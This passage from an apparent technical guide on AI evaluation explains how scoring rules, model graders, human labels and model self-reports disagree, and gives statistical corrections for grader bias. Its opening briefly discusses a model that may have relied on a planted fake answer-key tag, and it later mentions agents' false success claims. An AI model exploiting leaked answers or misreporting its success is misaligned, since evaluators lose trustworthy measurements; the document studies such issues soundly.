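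One of Young's examples shows how hard it can be to judge dependence. After seeing the fake answer-key tag, a model wrote that option D seemed "most consistent with the expected format". The phrase matched no keyword, but Sonnet classified it as an indirect reference to the tag. Sonnet may have been right, or this may have been a false positive. Young had no human labels to check it against, and kappa and McNemar's test compare the rules only with each other.

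The gap between rules can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that one method scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model grader.

### Factual answers under two rules

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found that two ways of marking the same answers ranked twelve models in very different orders, even though each question had a correct answer, which should leave less room for rival definitions. The models answered 406 factual questions about Indian financial regulations, using passages supplied with the questions.

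The first rule, string matching, accepts an answer if its text matches the reference answer exactly or closely enough, or if it contains exactly the same set of numbers. For the 62 yes-or-no questions, it compares the first word. The second rule keeps the string-matching verdicts for those questions and uses phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to any of the twelve, to grade the other 344 answers from each model.

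The models scored between 75.1% and 89.7% under string matching, and between 87.2% and 94.8% under the model grader. Switching from string matching to the grader moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from tenth place (76.1%) to first (94.8%) and Gemma 3 4B from sixth to last. Only Kimi K2 kept its position. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, but with twelve models its 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.36. The rankings are therefore unlikely to agree closely, but we cannot conclude that one tends to reverse the other.

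Pall also tried a third rule, which accepts an answer if either of the first two does. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under string matching, joint seventh under the model grader and joint first under the combined rule, with 98.0%. The grader reviewed 99 of this model's answers that string matching had marked wrong, and accepted 93 of them. It also rejected 23 answers that string matching had accepted. The combined rule adds the 93 answers to the model's score without removing the 23. Young's panel rule has the same one-sided design.

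String matching clearly rejects some correct answers. To test the questions, Pall had a second person answer 180 of them, including 44 that required calculations, and scored those answers by string matching too. Eight of the 44 calculation answers failed to match. Pall checked these eight by hand and found that each agreed with the reference answer in substance, differing only in details such as units, date format or the steps shown. The instructions made such mismatches more likely for the models as well, because the models were told to show their working in calculations but also to write no preamble.

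The model grader is not necessarily right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4-mini gave the same verdict on 79.9% of the 874 answers that both graded, so at least one of them was wrong on each of the others, roughly a fifth of the total. Pall treats neither rule as the truth. String matching may be the better choice for a company whose software accepts answers in only one format, because a correct figure in the wrong format is still a failure there.

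Pall tested whether long answers explain the disagreement, since a wordy answer is less likely to match a short reference. After accounting for the model and the type of question, Pall found that length did not predict which rejected answers the grader would accept. The cause of the disagreement remains unknown. DeepSeek came last partly because of the conditions of the original run. When Pall ran 11 of the models again with a common limit on answer length and, for some, a different provider, DeepSeek's string-matching score rose by 10.6 points. No other model's score changed by more than 4.2 points.

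A marking rule can also distort the evaluation of other tools. Researchers test false-statement detectors against answers already marked true or false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) switched from marking those answers by word overlap with a reference to using a model grader, which had agreed better with people. The AUROC of one unchanged detector fell by as much as 45.9%.

### Using human labels to find the error

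To learn which scoring rule is wrong, someone has to establish what the model answered. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, did this for multiple-choice questions about images. A scoring program looks for the letter of the chosen option and needs a fallback rule for replies without one.

MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection, treats each reply as the option whose spelling is closest, however distant the match. In one case, the model was asked whether a part was defective and replied that the object was a nail. The scoring program converted this to "Yes" and marked it correct. Other benchmarks mark such replies wrong or choose an option at random.

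Hasan and Lwowski scored five models' stored replies to 1,670 MMAD questions using two fallback rules for unclear replies. Under the closest-spelling rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When unclear replies counted as wrong, their scores fell to 44.4% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores did not change. The rule's effect therefore depended on the model, but across the benchmarks in the study, changing only the fallback rule produced no robust change in the rankings.

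Two people, one of them an author, then labelled a sample of the replies from Pixtral and Llama without seeing the correct answers or the programs' verdicts. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both labelled. In the 110 unclear replies, the model had committed to an option only 23% of the time and had given the right answer in words 17% of the time, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% of them correct. For this sample, that rule's score was 55 points too high, while counting every unclear reply as wrong gave a score 17 points too low.

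On a medical benchmark, the closest-spelling rule was too strict with Llama instead of too lenient. In a sample of 48 replies, it rejected 15 correct answers and gave credit for 4 correct answers that Llama had not given. These counts rely on labels from a model grader, which Hasan and Lwowski had first checked against a person. Much of the error came from a separate flaw in that benchmark's program, which compares spellings even when the reply contains a clear answer letter. Across the whole benchmark, the program replaced a correct letter with a wrong option in 153 of Llama's 600 replies. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rule that is too lenient on one benchmark will also be too lenient on another.

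Models that always name an option avoid the fallback, but the program that reads the letter can still score them wrongly. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking repeats the list of options in its reasoning before it answers. Of the thirteen versions of the scoring program that come with MMAD, eleven use the last letter they find and two use the first. The same replies score 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first. The first-letter rule is almost certainly the wrong one, because the last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies that Hasan and Lwowski could compare.

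## How to detect bias that comes from the source

Hasan and Lwowski could identify the faulty scoring rule because each reply either gave the right option or did not. Traits like caution or deference have no answer key, but evaluators can still look for bias by measuring several traits with several sources and checking which measurements agree.

### The same models under four sources

Contreras did this for 25 models from 17 developers, using self-reports, human ratings, model graders and text counts. Most earlier studies had given models questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch with behaviour could mean only that the questions covered the wrong traits. Contreras wrote 300 questions about ways language models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. There were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered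 every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

Contreras then looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together across the models, and kept 100 that measured five traits. To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each trait, and sent each to every model five times, which produced 2,500 responses. One user asks when the Roman Empire fell, which a model can answer in a line or in several paragraphs. Another plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks what the model thinks.

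People and model graders rated the responses on the same five points.

| Trait | What the raters judged |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Did the model address the user's own situation or give a generic answer? |
| Deference | Did it defer to the user or offer its own judgement? |
| Guardedness | Did it hold back from what the user asked? |
| Boldness | Was its approach original or conventional? |
| Verbosity | Did it give more information than the user asked for? |

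The model graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between them they rated all 2,500 responses, but none rated responses from its own developer's models. The human raters were 151 people recruited online, who gave 906 ratings across 300 of the responses, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Contreras also used a program to count words, formatting, exclamation marks and certain phrases, such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

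### The matrix of traits and methods

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leaderboard that gives each model a single score assumes, in effect, that the measurement method contributes nothing to that score. Campbell and Fiske's matrix tests this assumption by listing the correlation between every pair of measurements. Leaving aside the text counts, five traits and three sources give 15 measurements and 105 pairs.

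In 15 of the pairs, two sources measure the same trait, so the correlation should be high. In another 30, one source measures two different traits. A high correlation there could mean that the traits really go together, or that the source creates the link, as the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty seem to have done. The remaining 60 pairs share neither a trait nor a source. Under a standard rule, each same-trait correlation should be the strongest in its row and column of the matrix.

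These are Contreras's same-trait correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Humans and model graders | Self-report and humans | Self-report and model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

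People and model graders broadly agreed about which models showed more of each trait, except for deference. The self-reports did not match either set of ratings. The 95% interval for the average correlation between self-report and human ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out moderate agreement on average, though individual traits could still show it.

Self-reported scores for two different traits often correlated more strongly than self-reported and human-rated scores for the same trait. Self-reported deference and guardedness correlated at −0.64, and responsiveness and boldness at −0.63. This suggests that the self-report method affects the scores, but it doesn't prove it, because deferential models might really be less guarded. If human ratings of deference and guardedness also correlated at about −0.64, the link would probably be real, but Contreras reports correlations between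 different traits only for self-reports.

Self-report scores stopped agreeing when only the type of question changed. Contreras wrote scenarios to measure the same tendencies as the rated statements, but the two sets of scores had an average correlation of −0.07.

A matrix can look much better when its methods are similar. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They collected 1,250 sets of answers from each model by varying a short biography and the wording around each item. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. For PaLM 62B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.05, lower than the 0.29 between different traits. The matrix therefore showed that PaLM's answers were incoherent.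 But GPT-4o's 0.90 is a correlation between two self-reports, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is closer to reliability than to validity.

As with the planted hints, a low correlation between sources may reflect different definitions of the trait. In Contreras's questionnaire, a model scores as more guarded partly by agreeing that it values accuracy over being agreeable and treats interactions as exchanges of information. The raters judged only whether the model held back from the request. A businesslike model that answers everything could therefore score high on the questionnaire and low with the raters, and both scores would be accurate.

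### Allowing for unreliable ratings

Noise in either measurement also lowers a correlation. If the reliability of both is known, an evaluator can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages across the models. After 1,000 such splits, one more step was necessary, because half the ratings are less reliable than all of them. If the halves correlate at h, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set as

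reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

For verbosity the result was 0.31, which means that the halves correlated at only about 0.18. The models' self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable (0.99), so their reliability can be left out of the calculation. The correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity becomes

0.40 / √0.31 ≈ 0.72

Contreras gives 0.71, presumably from unrounded figures. The highest correlation normally possible with such noisy ratings is about 0.56, the square root of 0.31, so the observed 0.40 is much closer to full agreement than it looks.

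The correction makes little difference to the other four traits. Responsiveness rises from 0.18 to 0.26 and boldness from 0.10 to 0.14, while deference and guardedness both end at −0.18. Guardedness is the clearest case because it has the most reliable human ratings (0.62) and the closest agreement between people and model graders, so noise cannot explain why self-reports fail to match the ratings.

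Dividing by a small number also magnifies uncertainty. Before the correction, the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 stretches it from about −0.3 to 1.25, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The corrected figure is a very imprecise best guess. The correction also removes only random error, so any mistake that all the raters share remains.

No correction can help when reliability is close to zero. On the four requests written to test responsiveness, self-reports correlated with human ratings at −0.42, which would suggest that models that called themselves more responsive were less so. But the estimated reliability of those ratings was −0.01, so the correlation can't be interpreted. On the four requests written to test guardedness, the correlation was 0.35 instead of −0.14. Self-reported caution may predict behaviour better when a request calls for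 caution, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested.

### Testing for a shared bias

Self-reports clearly agreed with the model graders on only one trait, responsiveness. The correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.18 between self-reports and human ratings. The models and the graders may have learned in training a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, one that people don't fully share.

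To test this, suppose that the opposite is true and that a single cause, the models' real responsiveness, is all that links the three sources. Let a, b and c be the strength of its link to the self-reports, the model graders and the human ratings, each between 0 and 1. Then

self-report and model graders = a × b

model graders and humans = b × c

self-report and humans = a × c

Multiplying the first two correlations gives a × b² × c, which cannot be more than a × c because b² is at most 1. With a single cause, the correlation between self-reports and humans should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31 (Contreras gives 0.32, again presumably from unrounded figures), but the observed correlation was only 0.18.

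Noise in the human ratings does not by itself explain the shortfall, because it weakens c, which lowers the expected correlation and the minimum by the same proportion. But chance could explain it, because there are only 25 models. Contreras estimates the difference between the observed correlation and the minimum at −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.07. Since the interval includes zero, a single common cause remains possible. Much of the uncertainty comes from the correlation between humans and model graders, whose interval runs from 0.06 to 0.86. If the true correlation between them were 0.30, the minimum would be 0.16, which is below the observed 0.18.

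Contreras also used Steiger's test, which compares two correlations that have a measurement in common. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this was one of five traits, and if none of them had a real difference, at least one of five independent tests would still give a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Noise also directly lowers the human correlation. Correcting for reliability raises it from 0.18 to 0.26, while the other correlation stays at 0.53.

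There are other reasons for caution. An earlier version of the analysis did reject a single common cause, but Contreras had not reversed the scores of some statements, and the result weakened when the error was fixed. The paper's published correlations also do not match those calculated from the model-grader scores it lists for each model. Contreras has released the data, so someone else could rerun the test.

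Any shared bias does not seem to come from obvious features of style. When Contreras adjusted for response length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation of self-reports with model graders rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and their correlation with humans rose to 0.30, still below the new minimum of 0.39. Adjusting for length and formatting, as arenas do, would therefore not remove this bias.

### Why model graders can agree and still be wrong

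Evaluators often check model graders by comparing them with each other. This reveals errors that differ between graders, but a shared error makes the graders agree more. Suppose each grader's score is the true trait (variance 1) plus the grader's own random error (variance 0.5). Any two graders will correlate at 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, and each will correlate with the truth at 1 / √1.5 = 0.82.

If all the graders also share a bias that is unrelated to the trait and, like the trait, has a variance of 1, agreement between graders rises to 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, while each grader's correlation with the truth falls to 1 / √2.5 = 0.63. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would conclude that the graders had improved. Averaging more of these graders cannot raise the correlation with the truth above 0.71.

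Finding shared errors requires labels from outside the group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 of them, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

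effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding graders with equally correlated errors could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if the votes had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and a minority answer to an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a mistake.

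More capable graders do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they counted as only about 1.4 independent votes. On the same pairs, a panel of five smaller models, each used with two prompts, averaged only 63% accuracy but counted as about 3.75 independent votes.

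Using graders from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the graders had the same prompt.

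Ignoring this dependence can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. This can happen when ten graders judge 100 pairs and an evaluator treats the 1,000 votes as separate observations. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such sets of 100 pairs from one part of their data. In 28% of them, counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result, but treating each pair as one observation did not.

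### What text counts add

A word count does not depend on anyone's idea of a good answer, so it can help explain why two other sources disagree. In Contreras's data, the model graders' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The raters had to judge whether a response contained more than the user asked for, so a long answer to a question that needs one isn't verbose. The model graders may therefore have relied too much on length.

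Much of the difference that Contreras treats as direct evidence of this bias could be noise. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and correcting for that raises their correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79 (0.44 divided by the square root of 0.31). The model graders' 0.87 would also rise if corrected, but probably by less, because they rated all 2,500 responses. People may therefore rely on length nearly as much as the model graders do.

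As with arena votes, even a strong correlation between grades and length doesn't prove bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.6 to 0.7, but concluded, after comparing the models that wrote the answers, that the graders were not rewarding length. A more direct test is to add irrelevant text to an answer and see whether its grade changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* did this with a fixed piece of harmless padding and found length bias in both the small model Qwen3-1.7B (0.547) and the stronger MiniMax (about 0.13).

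Text counts can also test self-reports without a rater. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with word count, compared with 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and 0.35 with offers of further help. Models that call themselves verbose may therefore add more disclaimers and offers, which people notice, without writing longer answers overall.

The counts also need checking. Contreras's count of refusal phrases correlated at −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded to people. The phrases include advice to consult a doctor or lawyer, which a model can add to a full and helpful answer. Contreras rejected the count as a measure of guardedness. Without the human ratings, the count's correlation of 0.39 with self-reported guardedness could have looked like evidence that the self-reports were accurate.

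### A sequence of checks

An evaluator with two data sources can look for bias in five steps. In this invented example, people and a model grader rate 100 responses from each of three models for guardedness, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Human average | Grader average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.60 | +0.27 |

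Both sources in a comparison should rate the same responses. In Contreras's study, the correlation between humans and model graders on guardedness was 0.63 when the graders' averages covered all 2,500 responses, and 0.78 when they covered only the 300 that people had rated. The higher figure isn't a fair estimate for ordinary responses either, because Contreras chose the 300 to cover the full range of the graders' scores. A random sample is safer for estimating levels. Human raters should work blind, as in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which hid the model's identity and the grader's scores from its three raters.

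**Comparing average scores** can reveal a difference that a correlation would miss. In the example, the grader's average is 0.27 points higher than the human one. This comparison also requires that a given score mean the same thing on both scales. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.91 points between human and model-grader scores on a five-point scale. The grader had scored from 0 to 1, and the researchers rescaled its scores to run from 1 to 5. Part of the difference could come from that conversion, since a grader's 0.5 becomes a 3 but may not mean the same as a person's 3.

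One way to detect bias from the source is to compare how each source ranks the models. People rate model C as the most guarded, followed by B and A. The grader puts B first and C last. A rank correlation summarises such differences but is very imprecise when there are only a few models. The same study of interpretive responses found a rank correlation of 0.60 between human and grader scores, with a p-value of 0.28, so the apparent agreement could easily be chance. Even with 25 models, Contreras's intervals typically extend about 0.4 either side of the estimate. Detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80% probability would take about 50 models.

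The evaluator can test for an interaction between source and model by comparing the models' gaps. This test uses every response, so it works with only a few models. The interaction for a model is its gap minus the average gap, which for C is −0.2 − 0.27 = −0.47. If the gaps for individual responses have a standard deviation of 1 point, each model's average gap has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two models' average gaps has a standard error of about 0.14. The gaps for A and C differ by 0.7, five times that standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If several responses answer the same request, they are not independent, and the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole requests. For yes-or-no verdicts, McNemar's test can compare the two sources' rates for each model, and kappa can measure how well the sources agree case by case.

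The same comparison works for families of models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* calculated the gap between grader and human scores separately for GPT and Claude models, to see whether the grader favoured either. A single statistical model can also estimate several possible biases across many graders at once. *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to do this for self-preference and length bias, using simulated data. The test may also find almost no difference between graders. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores when graders had a fixed rubric and the official answer, but reliability fell sharply without the official answer.

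To find out why the grader treats model C differently, the evaluator should read the responses from C where the human and grader ratings differ most, without knowing which rating came from which source. They might find that C often avoids a question by politely changing the subject, and that people count this as holding back but the grader does not. If the instructions never mentioned evasion, the people and the grader were using different definitions of holding back. If the instructions told both to count evasion, the grader made an error.

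The sample should also include some cases where the sources agree, because reading only disagreements would miss errors that both sources make. In Contreras's data, Llama 4 Maverick would be a good disagreement to start with. It described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Reading its responses would show whether it avoided users' questions or whether something else in the responses seemed guarded to the raters.

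## How to correct a biased score

If a grader treats some models differently, an evaluator can either change the grader or keep its verdicts and correct the score. To correct the score, the evaluator needs reference labels, usually from people, for some of the outputs to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

### Two error rates

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that a source reports. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not report. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and fails 100 others. A grader that accepts 90 of the completed tasks and rejects 80 of the failed ones has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

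The raw rate is the share of outputs that the grader accepts, rightly or wrongly:

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

This is the formula for an agent's claimed success rate, with the grader's verdicts in place of the agent's claims. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

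and solving for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model graders. The paper's example grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so it overestimates true rates below 75% and underestimates those above. A model with a true rate of 30% scores 48%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 84%, so a gap of 60 points shrinks to 36.

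### A reversed ranking

If the grader's error rates differ between models, the raw scores can put the models in the wrong order. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Raw rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected with its own error rates | Corrected with average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

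For model A, the calculation is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. For model B, it is 0.32 / 0.55 = 0.58. B's raw score is 2 points higher than A's, but its true rate is 13 points lower. The grader accepts 40% of B's failures and only 20% of A's.

The last column uses the average sensitivity (0.925) and specificity (0.70) for both models, and B is still ahead. Applying the same error rates to both models can never change their order, because the formula subtracts the same number from each raw rate and divides by the same number. It only widens the gap, here from 2 points to about 3. The evaluator therefore needs labelled outputs from each model to estimate its error rates separately.

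### Error rates from an earlier version

Labelling every new model is expensive, but reusing the previous version's error rates can make a comparison between versions less accurate. Suppose A is the old version and B is the new one. With A's error rates, B's corrected score is 0.52 / 0.70 = 0.74, which is 16 points too high. The error in the comparison is then slightly larger than the 15 points it was without any correction.

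The size of this error depends on how much the grader's behaviour has changed. The grader's acceptance rate is 5 percentage points higher for B's successes than for A's, and 20 points higher for B's failures. This raises B's raw rate by 0.05 × 0.58 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.11, or 11 points. The formula then divides those 11 points by A's denominator of 0.70, which gives an error of about 16 points.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on real agents. From 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all used the same simple agent software, the study chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts. Three model graders judged the agents' patches for 250 issues, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference labels. Correcting the scores with the graders' error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5.

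In 32 of the 60 combinations of grader and version pair, the grader's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight cases, a grader's verdicts seemed to show an improvement that the test results could not establish. The graders' rankings still correlated with the tests' at 0.71 to 0.79, so someone who checked only the correlation might have been reassured.

The graders also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of a different agent, OpenHands, on the same issues, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Stronger agents' failed patches may look more convincing. Some may also be correct patches that the benchmark's flawed tests rejected, which would be more common among strong agents' failures. Nobody has yet reviewed the patches by hand to find out.

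Some monitoring tools regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can show that the grader has changed, but not that it makes different errors on a new agent's work. Li cites a method called ANCHOR, which adjusts the old error rates for observed features of the new outputs. Li also cites a study that found corrections did not carry over between agents on tau2-bench.

### Small denominators and wide intervals

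The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55 gives a denominator of 0.15, so an error of 3 points in the raw rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. With this grader, a raw rate of 0.40 would give a corrected rate of −0.33, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues' program replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1, but this does not make the estimate more informative.

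The best grader that Advani tested for false success had an AUROC of about 0.64. For a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the formula's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) would be about 0.28. Dividing by this would multiply every error by about 3.6.

The error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainties as

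variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − corrected)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + corrected² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term.

Suppose the grader in the ranking example marked 1,000 outputs from each model, and people labelled another 100 successes and 100 failures from each. The 95% margin of error on the corrected score is about 8 points for A and 10 for B. A leads by 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 26 points, so the 400 human labels are barely enough to show that A is better.

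The number of labels an evaluator needs depends heavily on the case. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide when the raw rate is 0.30, the sensitivity is 0.90, the specificity is 0.70 and the grader has marked an unlimited number of outputs. This case is unusually easy because the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. At a raw rate of 0.50, the corrected rate is 0.33, and the same formula requires about 880 labels, split evenly between successes and failures. Labelling a random sample of the outputs and ignoring the grader would require only about 340 labels.

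This correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the grader is quite accurate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. When both are 0.90, the correction is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

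They also tested how often each method ranked six chatbots in the same order as the human votes. They used 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the error rates and the rest to score the chatbots, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

| Grader | Correct order from raw verdicts | Correct order after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
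| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of comparisons for the error rates | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts were already good, and a correction based on few labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With four times as many labels, the correction helped.

The same trade-off applies to grades with several levels. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that tended to avoid extremes when giving conference papers one of six grades. It rated 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when only 250 belonged there. The correction reduced the count to 264.5 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. The correction also requires an estimate of how often the grader mistakes each grade for each of the others, so rare grades need extra labels.

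### Labelling a random subset

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's bias without dividing by a small number. The grader scores every output, and people score a random subset. The evaluator finds how far the grader's average is above the human average on that subset, then subtracts this difference from the grader's average over all the outputs. Suppose the grader's average is 0.78 over all the outputs. On the subset, its average is 0.80 and the human average is 0.68, so its scores are 0.12 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.78 − 0.12 = 0.66.

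The method works for ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and it doesn't require the grader to be accurate. The subset must be random, though. If people label only the outputs that look doubtful, the difference on those outputs is a poor estimate of the difference on the rest.

The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

estimate = human average on the subset + weight × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on the subset)

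Here the grader scored the subset 2 points higher than the outputs as a whole, so the subset was probably slightly better than average and the human score of 0.68 is probably slightly too high. Plain prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1. A tuned version chooses the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. When the grader has marked far more outputs than people have, this weight is the covariance of the human and grader verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts. If people label a random subset, the corrected-rate formula also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1 divided by its denominator.

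To compare the methods, suppose that 16% of the outputs in the subset are accepted only by the grader and 4% only by people. The grader's sensitivity is then 0.94 and its specificity is 0.50. The last column assumes that the grader marks a very large number of outputs.

| Method | Weight | Estimate | Labels for a margin of 5 points either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.68 | 334 |
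| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.6 | 0.67 | 246 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.66 | 285 |
| Corrected-rate formula | 2.3 | 0.63 | 929 |

The corrected-rate formula needs almost four times as many labels as the tuned version because a small chance difference between the subset and the full set changes its estimate a lot. With the best weight, the tuned version is never less precise than human labels alone, because a weight of zero removes a useless grader's scores from the estimate.

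The corrected-rate formula works better than prediction-powered inference when the labels come from an older set with a different share of successes. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and the model's true rate is 50%. The raw rate is then 60%. If the labelled set has a true rate of 25%, the grader overstates the rate on that set by 20 points, so prediction-powered inference gives 40%. The corrected-rate formula still gives 50% if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Li's results show how risky that assumption can be, so an evaluator who can get new labels should usually label a random sample of the outputs being scored.

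A third approach, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), includes the grader's error rates in a single statistical model. One version of the model lets those rates vary between groups of outputs.

### A limit on the savings

Under random labelling, the best a grader can do is make each human label worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. In the last example r is 0.51, so each label is worth 1.36. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can exceed this for yes-or-no verdicts, however many outputs the grader marks.

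Their main theorem shows that r² cannot exceed 0.5 if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Such a grader can at most halve the number of human labels required.

Two graders with the same accuracy can save different numbers of human labels. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a grader misjudges 100 of the 1,000. At best, the grader rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Each human label, combined with the grader's verdicts, then gives as much precision as 1.8 human labels alone. At worst, the grader accepts every answer. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information, so they save no labels.

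A grader that is right 90% of the time can still rank two models incorrectly, because it can score one 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, unless something else is known about the errors, a grader would have to be right more than 99% of the time on both models to guarantee the correct ranking when their scores differ by 2 points.

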